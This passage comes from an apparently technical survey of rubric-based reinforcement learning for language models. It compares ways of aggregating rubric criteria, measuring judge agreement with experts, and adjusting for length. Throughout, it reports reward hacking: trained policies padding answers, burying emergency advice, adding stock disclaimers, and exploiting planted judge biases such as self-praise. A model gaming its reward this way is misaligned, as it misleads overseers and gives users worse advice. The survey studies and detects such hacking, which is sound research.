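A smaller experiment helps to separate the two effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, using implicit aggregation for all the rubrics:

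| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

Criteria alone and a reference answer alone each add about 8 points, and together they add 12. So a rubric still helps a developer who already has good reference answers, but they should expect it to add much less than 31%.

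Implicit aggregation did better overall than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. The weights seem to have mattered little. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2.

### Higher scores and worse advice

HealthBench's score is a weighted sum, so it can't show whether a policy has learned to replace essential advice with easier points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested for this by training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, using GRPO and a weighted sum, then scoring its answers to HealthBench conversations in two ways. *Coverage* is the usual HealthBench score, on criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on the benchmark's physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.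 One such criterion is whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved intermediate checkpoints, appropriateness dropped by 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained policy's answer to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physician criteria that applied.

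The researchers explain this by how much reward each criterion gives for the effort of meeting it. A correct decision about emergency care may earn the same as a reminder to drink water, but the reminder is much easier to produce. They tested this explanation before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measuring how the reward changed. On a 100-point scale, naming a checklist item without explaining it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. These last two changes are within the judge's noise, since merely paraphrasing an answer added 1.1. A policy could therefore drop its key advice, mention one more medical term and still earn a higher reward. Anyone designing a rubric can run the same check with a few hundred judgements.

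### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions. In an emergency, these might cover ruling out danger, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A dimension earns its weight only if the response meets all its positive criteria and commits none of its faults:

reward = Σ (weight of each satisfied dimension) / Σ (weight of each dimension)

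The weight of a dimension is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. Suppose one dimension of the eviction rubric consists of (a) and avoiding (f), and another consists of (b) to (e). Their weights are 18 and 12, so response A gets 18/30 = 0.60 and response B gets 12/30 = 0.40. A now scores higher than B, even though the verdicts haven't changed.

Grouping also changes how much the policy gains by improving on one criterion. Suppose it meets each of (b), (c) and (e) half the time, independently. Going from never listing documents to always listing them would then raise the average reward by 12/30 × 0.5³ = 0.05. If the policy meets the other three 90% of the time, the increase is 0.29. The increase is always 2/30, or about 0.07, under the weighted sum with credit for avoided faults. Grouping therefore rewards an improvement on one item more when the policy already meets the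 others more often. The disadvantage is that a reply that meets (a) to (d) scores no better than response A, because it doesn't mention settlement.

A language model forms the groups once, before training, and rewrites each as a paragraph. It also adds a *failure clause*, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the response fail the whole dimension. The training judge gives one verdict per paragraph. A practitioner needs to review the failure clauses. In the researchers' example about a car accident, the dimension for recognising an emergency fails any reply that doesn't say whether the patient may eat or drink, even if it tells him to go to hospital at once.

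The next table gives the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with several *controls*, in which the researchers changed something other than the aggregation.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
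| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria in groups, without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing the weights didn't help. A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy so close to the untrained model that it gained little coverage. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points. The researchers also had GPT-5.6-luna evaluate the finished policies, and the ranking barely changed. But this only tests the choice of evaluation judge. Every reward in the table came from the same small model, Doubao-mini, and a stronger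 training judge might have changed the results.

ProRubric's 36.8 is a partial recovery, still 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out most of what the coverage criteria require. They attribute the remaining gap to ProRubric still adding up the dimensions, which lets a response make up for failing one with the others. In the car accident example, recognising the emergency accounts for 59 of 233 points, so a reply that fails it can still score 0.75.

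The elaborate grouping may not be necessary. One overall score for the original checklist did about as well on both measures and varied less between training runs. On an 8-billion-parameter model it reached an appropriateness of 47.6, against 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum. Giving partial credit within each dimension also worked as well as the all-or-nothing rule. In all the successful versions, no single criterion earns points by itself. ProRubric does at least give a separate verdict on each dimension, which makes it easier to see why a response lost points.

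Other results in the paper show that the choice of criteria matters too. The researchers added one heavily weighted criterion to each rubric, requiring a reply to address the question, leave out side issues and fit the person who had asked. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. Excluding it makes sense in an experiment, but a developer has no reason to leave it out. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar reversal on missing criteria, and aggregation and missing criteria could both be causes.

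The model with the highest appropriateness score was trained without a reward. The researchers fine-tuned it to imitate answers supplied with RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. However, the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond. For a developer who has good answers to imitate, this method is still worth trying before training against a rubric.

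Language models did all the judging, and the measured loss from the weighted sum depends heavily on which model judged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, measured a loss of 28 points, while Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, measured only 8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it does worse on complex responses. In comparisons without any rubric, it chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%. The harm from the weighted sum seems well supported, but whether ProRubric improves on the untrained model remains open until physicians compare the answers.

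### Credit that depends on another criterion

ProRubric treats all the criteria in a group alike. But sometimes one criterion is worth little unless the response meets another, while the reverse isn't true. Listing documents for a court case helps the tenant less if she misses the deadline to take part in it, but the deadline is useful even without the list. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines *false credit propagation* as counting a reward or penalty when the condition that justifies it is absent. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should mainly apply if the response gives medical advice.

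Their method, GEAR, represents these dependencies as a graph. Each link runs from a condition to a criterion that depends on it and has a *retention factor*, λ, the share of the credit that survives if the condition fails. The default is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 where the criterion doesn't apply at all without the condition. If the judge gives criterion i a probability pᵢ, and j is the condition it depends on, the adjusted probability is

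qᵢ = pᵢ × [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ]

If there are several conditions, pᵢ is multiplied by one such bracket for each. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with qᵢ in place of sᵢ.

Suppose the deadline is a strong prerequisite for documents and settlement, but not for jurisdiction or legal aid. Response B omits the deadline, so documents and settlement each count for 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points instead of 2. B's reward falls from 0.55 to (5 + 3 + 0.4 + 0.4)/22 = 0.40, below response A's 0.45. If the judge gave the deadline a probability of 0.5, documents and settlement would keep 60% of their credit.

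Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with the plain sum and with a *hard gate*, which removes all dependent credit when the condition fails. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training, averaged over three runs:

| Aggregation | HealthBench-500 | WritingBench | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

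The largest relative gain over the sum, 15.5%, came from a Llama model on the health questions. GEAR also reduced false credit by 96.5%, which is expected because it removes credit according to the same kind of dependency. The benchmark gains are more informative, but the health score again measures coverage, which rose in the ProRubric experiments even as appropriateness collapsed, so Lv and colleagues' results don't show whether GEAR prevents that collapse. A person or model must also identify the dependencies in every rubric, and a mistaken dependency would remove credit that the response deserves.

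The hard gate probably did worse than the plain sum because judges make mistakes. If a judge overlooks the deadline in a good reply, the reply loses all the credit that depends on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* nevertheless uses an even stricter gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. With the deadline as the only essential criterion, response A would keep its 0.45 and response B would get nothing. This prevents a reply from making up for a missing deadline with credit from other criteria. But if the policy hardly ever mentions deadlines, every response in most groups will score zero, and the policy will learn nothing from those groups. A strict gate therefore suits a policy that already meets the essential criterion in some of its responses, and a judge that rarely gets that criterion wrong.

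### Removing criteria at random

A policy can also exploit a rubric by learning stock phrases or layouts that satisfy general criteria, such as "well organised", on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* makes such habits less profitable by ignoring some criteria at each training step. If mᵢ is 1 for the criteria that remain and 0 for the others, the reward is

reward = Σ mᵢwᵢsᵢ / Σ mᵢwᵢ

All responses to a prompt must be graded on the same selection of criteria, or their rewards wouldn't be comparable. Each training step uses a new selection of at least three criteria. Evaluation uses the whole rubric.

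The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and measured quality with a stronger judge on separate benchmarks. On research questions, removing half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. On difficult health questions, the largest gain was from 23.2 to 26.2, for the 4-billion-parameter model. That was the only model they trained twice with this setting on medical data, and the second run reached only 23.1, so the medical gain could be chance. The research gain is larger, but it comes from a single run.

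Dropout mainly slows the decline after a policy reaches its best score. On the research questions, the policies peaked at about the same score, but the ordinary policy then fell 21.5 points, while the two trained with dropout fell 16.4 and 18.0. A developer who regularly tests the policy with a stronger judge could stop training near the peak and get much of the same benefit.

Dropout is also less effective when criteria overlap. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called *block dropout* removes similar criteria together, which raises the chance of removing both to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in every comparison. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses in a group differed most scored 1.2 points lower than leaving the rubric unchanged.

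Dropout doesn't solve the problem with response B. If it keeps three of the six eviction criteria at random, criterion (a) remains in half of the selections. Response A scores higher in that half, because no two of the other criteria add up to 10 points, and response B scores higher in the rest. Dropout therefore makes the preference for B less consistent, but it doesn't make the deadline a condition of a good score.

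### Normalising each reward separately

Some information is lost after the criteria have been added up because GRPO scales small and large differences within a group to the same size, as an earlier example showed. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with several rewards. Suppose there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the better response earns both rewards.

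Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁)/(standard deviation of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂)/(standard deviation of r₂) + …

It then rescales the results over the whole training batch. Before this rescaling, and with equal weights, the response that earns both rewards gets +1.41 and the one that earns a single reward gets +0.71.

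Applying this to a rubric would strengthen the signal from rare successes. If one reply in 16 states the deadline, its normalised score on (a) is nearly 4, whereas if eight do, each of those eight gets about 1. That could help a policy learn essential advice it seldom gives. But it would equally magnify a single mistaken pass on a criterion that every other reply fails.

GDPO outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME competition problems. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and on tool use the model failed to learn the required format. This is some evidence against dropping the division, although dropping it otherwise seems sensible for rubric scores. But these experiments combined only two or three rewards that a program could check, so they provide little evidence about combining thirty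 criteria scored by a fallible judge.

Another of their findings applies more directly to advice. When one goal is much easier than another, raising the weight of the harder goal often fails because the policy keeps improving on the easy one. Counting the easy reward only when the hard one reached a set threshold worked better. Similarly, tripling the weight of critical criteria made no difference in the ProRubric experiments.

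### When adding up is appropriate

A weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that it gives partial credit, which a single right-or-wrong reward can't do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rubrics based on scientific and technical documents, and the model improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to those documents.

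The ProRubric researchers also trained separate policies for other fields and scored them on four general criteria. One was appropriateness, which includes whether a response puts the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. One clue is that merely naming a checklist item earned a clear reward in medicine and almost none in writing. The weighted sum is therefore safer in writing than in the other fields, but not necessarily the best choice, since ProRubric raised appropriateness in writing by 24.3 points.

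The case for adding up the criteria is stronger for research questions. A reader who asks for the methods used in a field benefits from each additional method, and leaving one out doesn't make the others useless. On ResearchQA, which measures this kind of coverage, the weighted sum scored 62.9 to ProRubric's 61.1 with the smaller model, and 65.8 to 64.9 with the larger one. The weighted sum scored higher with both models, as expected, but the difference was small and varied between runs.

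The same test can apply to parts of a rubric. If each item helps on its own, it should earn its own points, so it usually makes sense to split a list of warning signs into separate criteria. If missing one item makes the others useless or dangerous, they belong in a group or behind a condition. In the eviction rubric, only (a) and the avoidance of (f) need to hold together, while (b) to (e) can earn points separately. Response A still gets 0.60 and response B 0.40, but a reply that states the deadline and asks where the tenant lives now gets 23/30 = 0.77. This works because the essential pair has more weight than everything else combined. In a rubric with thirty criteria, the essential items usually won't outweigh the rest, and the smaller items should then count in full only when the response includes the essential advice.

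## Choosing the judge and checking that a higher score means a better answer

The reward can only be as accurate as the judge's verdicts, however the developer combines them. Before training, the developer can compare candidate judges' grades with experts' grades of the same responses. That comparison becomes less informative as training goes on, because the policy's responses change and may contain more of whatever the judge gets wrong. The developer therefore also needs to keep checking throughout the run.

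### Comparing a judge with experts

To choose a judge for PRBench, their law and finance benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three language models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. The answers came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each grader marked every criterion as met or not met.

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree. It can flatter a judge, because two graders who both say "met" most of the time will often agree by luck. Here are 100 made-up verdicts:

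| | Expert: met | Expert: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 50 | 10 |
| **Judge: not met** | 10 | 30 |

The two agree on 80 verdicts. Each says "met" 60% of the time, so if they did so at random they would still agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of verdicts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

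A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The *F1 score* is calculated separately for each kind of verdict, with the expert's verdicts taken as correct. For "met", it is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the expert shares) and recall (the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives). Both are 50/60, so F1 is 0.83. For "not met", both are 30/40, so F1 is 0.75. *Macro F1* is the average of the two, 0.79, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A judge that marked all 100 criteria as met would agree with the expert 60% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and its macro F1 only 0.38.

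These are the PRBench results. The figures for the models average their agreement with each of the two experts.

| Grader compared with an expert | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

By this test, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it costs less to run. If "met" was as common as in the made-up example, a kappa of 0.589 means the two experts disagreed on about one verdict in five.

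### Why human-level agreement is not enough for training

Agreement at this level is a reasonable standard for a judge that ranks finished models. A judge used for training needs more than this, because the agreement test uses answers from models that weren't trained against that judge. Suppose one answer in 200 says "talk to a lawyer soon" and the judge gives it credit for stating the tenant's deadline. The mistake hardly changes kappa, but training can teach the model to write that sentence in every answer.

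Kappa also doesn't measure whether the judge repeats the same mistake, and a policy can exploit repeated mistakes, as it can with classifiers. Two lawyers may disagree about borderline criteria for different reasons each time, but a language model is more likely to make the same mistake whenever a certain kind of sentence appears.

Mahmoud and colleagues have evidence that two judges can agree with experts almost equally well yet perform very differently in training. They compared their two training judges with experts' verdicts on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using about 3,200 verdicts each in medicine and science. In medicine, their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached a macro F1 of 0.763, and their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.802. This gap of 0.039 is about the same as the one between Claude Haiku 4.5 and o4-mini on PRBench. Yet only the weak judge's errors grew during training.

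### Comparing candidates with a panel of stronger models

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI also compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This time the responses came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the team was about to train, on 1,000 prompts in each field. "Wrong credit" means the judge credited a criterion that the panel did not, and "missed credit" means the reverse. All figures are percentages.

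| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, medicine | Wrong credit, science | Missed credit, medicine | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
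| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The three figures for each field add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all verdicts. The policy learns from the credit it receives, so a developer choosing a judge should calculate the share of that credit that is wrong, which is higher than wrong credit's share of all verdicts. In a related test, the panel credited the untrained policy with about 30% of the medical criteria by weight. If the same share applies here, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of its verdicts, and 10.3/33.5, or 31%, of that credit was wrong. The same estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is 15%.

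The table also suggests that a judge doesn't have to be very large to avoid GPT-4o-mini's errors. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel more than 90% of the time in both fields, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy with it. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly twice as much wrong credit in science as in medicine, so a judge that works in one field still needs to be tested in another.

Grading a whole rubric in one call can also reduce the cost. Mahmoud and colleagues did this throughout, and when they graded each medical criterion in a separate call, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

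### How the weak judge's errors grew

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the policy four times, once with each judge in each field, keeping all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the panel graded its answers. A criterion counts as *newly credited* if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is

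weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the weak judge newly credits a reply to the eviction summons for stating the deadline (10 points), addressing jurisdiction (5), naming free legal help (3) and listing documents (2). If the deadline credit is the only one that all three panel models reject, the exploitation rate is 10/20 = 50%. If even one of them accepts it, the rate is zero. The measure therefore tends to understate exploitation.

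In medicine, this rate climbed from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. The rough estimates from before training, 31% and 15%, were therefore fair predictions of where the medical runs would start, but they did not predict that the weak judge would get so much worse.

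The exploitation rate can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements, so it should be read together with the panel's own score. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so the policy did stop improving. HealthBench scores rose from 21.4 before training to 27.7 with the weak judge and 31.6 with the strong judge. The exploitation rates of larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the similar rise at three sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

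The 53,447 wrong credits mentioned earlier involved three kinds of error. The examples here are made up and use a criterion that requires the reply to say that a written answer must reach the court by 12 May.

| Error | Share | A reply that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "File a written answer with the court." |
| Treating something implied as if the reply had stated it | 34.6% | "The judge may rule against you if you respond too late." |
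| Accepting a related but different claim | 29.4% | "Mail your answer by 12 May." |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three errors were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already said to give credit only when a response met every part of a criterion, so telling a judge to be strict is evidently not enough. Splitting compound criteria would prevent the first error, and requiring the response to state something "explicitly" might reduce the second. Mahmoud and colleagues tested neither change.

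### A stopping signal without a second judge

The exploitation rate requires verdicts from three expensive models at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy. The policy first writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable those same responses are under the policy with and without the rubric:

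gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

If the two averages are −1.2 and −0.8, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is e^(−0.4), or 67%, as likely without the rubric as with it. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of response without the rubric that it already writes with it.

Those rubric-guided responses are a high target, since even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the criteria. That is about twice the highest score reached by the policy trained with the weak judge when it couldn't see them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. In all four runs, the gap measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak.

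The practical gain was small in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The signal is more useful in longer runs, where a policy has more time to get worse.

The gap also can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out, because its target is a response written to satisfy the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the resulting answers had serious faults of this kind.

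### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. In a *rubric-free comparison*, where the same three models judged the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

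In the rubric-free comparison, the panel models also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As the policy met more criteria that asked for content, it made more claims and more errors, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The rating instructions define factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer loses points even if its claims are as reliable as a shorter answer's. This is partly fair, because a wrong dose can hurt a patient even if the rest of the answer is correct.

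The comparison without a rubric isn't neutral, though, because its instructions are to rate conciseness and relevance before giving the overall rating, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. These instructions probably account for some of the 78.4%. With the same instructions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench questions, so the size of the reversal depends heavily on the questions. No physicians compared the answers, so it is uncertain how much worse off patients would be.

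Still, the overall rating fell less with the strong judge. In medicine, it fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and 2.3 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 with the strong judge and 1.7 with the weak one. But none of the four trained policies beat the untrained model in the rubric-free comparison.

### Missing penalties or the wrong sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward inclusion too heavily. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% depends on the response being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be wrong, irrelevant or bloated.

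The policy's gains followed this imbalance. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which fit almost any medical answer. Specific factual statements carry about half the total weight, but the policy improved on them only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

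ProRubric attributes a similar decline to the weighted sum, which lets minor items make up for a missing main recommendation. Its experiments separate the two explanations better because they changed the aggregation while keeping the criteria, and separately added a criterion about focus while keeping the sum. Each change recovered part of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weighted sum in every run and did not test rubrics with added penalties. They describe their evidence as correlational.

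Both explanations are probably right in part. The inclusion criteria reward the policy for adding material, and the weighted sum lets that material replace something more important. Grouping criteria can't penalize a wrong dose if no criterion mentions doses. Adding penalties may not help either if the judge applies them badly. Li and colleagues gave this explanation for the lower HealthBench score of their policy trained with penalties. So a developer should check the judge's verdicts on penalties separately before adding them to a reward.

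### Adjusting scores for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so even an accurate judge may give it a higher score without its being more useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) therefore reports HealthBench scores adjusted for length. OpenAI estimated the effect by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. On HealthBench's scale of 0 to 100, the adjustment is

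adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses the same adjustment. The two system cards give these HealthBench scores:

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
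| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

The adjustment changes some rankings. GPT-5.2 Instant has a higher raw score than GPT-5.5 Instant but a lower adjusted one. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant grows from 1.2 points to 3.6 because its answers are shorter.

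The effect can be much larger for a policy trained with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the strong judge, and its HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's formula would adjust those scores to 20.8 and 22.2, reducing the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. This calculation is rough because OpenAI fitted the formula to its own models, and a small model's extra text may earn fewer points. But length could account for much of the apparent improvement.

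For every extra 500 characters, OpenAI subtracts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses the physician-consensus criteria. Consensus scores are therefore less sensitive to length, but the models in the table all score about 95 on that version, so they are hard to tell apart.

A formula based on length penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding of the same length. That is acceptable for comparing models whose answers have similar lengths, especially if developers also publish the raw scores. It would be riskier in a training reward, because deleting 500 characters adds almost 3 points, so the policy could raise its score by cutting any passage of that length that earns less.

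### Planting a known bias in the judge

A real judge may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a single known bias to the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature

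They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The feature that earned a bonus was certain words, a blessing, praise of the response itself or a fixed format. They recorded the rubric score separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus without improving. They defined the start of hacking as the step where both the gap between the rubric score and the score with the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature, had passed set thresholds.

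| Feature that earns the bonus | Start of hacking, HealthBench | Start of hacking, VerInstruct | Final HealthBench score of the policy trained on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | step 91 | step 116 | 44.4 |
| Blessing | step 68 | did not occur | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | step 460 | step 478 | 36.1 |
| Fixed format | did not occur | step 301 | not reported |

The bonus for self-praise left the policy worse than the untrained model, which scored 42.8. The policies that exploited the words and the blessing lost most of the gain they would otherwise have made. Their scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, hardly changed, so a developer who checks only general ability could miss this damage.

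Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a judge's bias sooner if good answers already tend to have the feature the judge favors. In the first 60 steps on HealthBench, blessings were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was clearly less common in successful ones. Training on the rubric score would therefore discourage self-praise at first, and the policy would take longer to discover the judge's bonus for it. The evidence is limited to six runs, and the pattern holds within each dataset but not across both. Hacking with certain words started later on VerInstruct, even though those words were more strongly linked with success there. Still, it makes sense to look first for biases toward features that good advice often has, such as disclaimers and headings.

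Once hacking starts, it seems to spread faster when the policy can produce the feature more easily. When told directly to use the fixed format, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Hacking with the format also spread more slowly.

A bonus of 0.5 is very large for a rubric score that mostly lies between 0 and 1, and most natural biases are probably weaker. Bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave similar patterns, but the experiment is better evidence of how a policy exploits an obvious bias than of how often real judges have a bias that matters. The self-praise runs are the most useful warning because they went well for more than 450 steps before hacking began.

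Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs without seeing the planted bias or the separate rubric score. It compares answers from different stages of training, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and counts how often that feature appears. Over the six runs, the best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time failed to detect hacking in three of the six. A person reading the logs should likewise compare early and late answers to the same prompts, because a blessing at the end of a single answer looks harmless. All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

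### A monitoring routine

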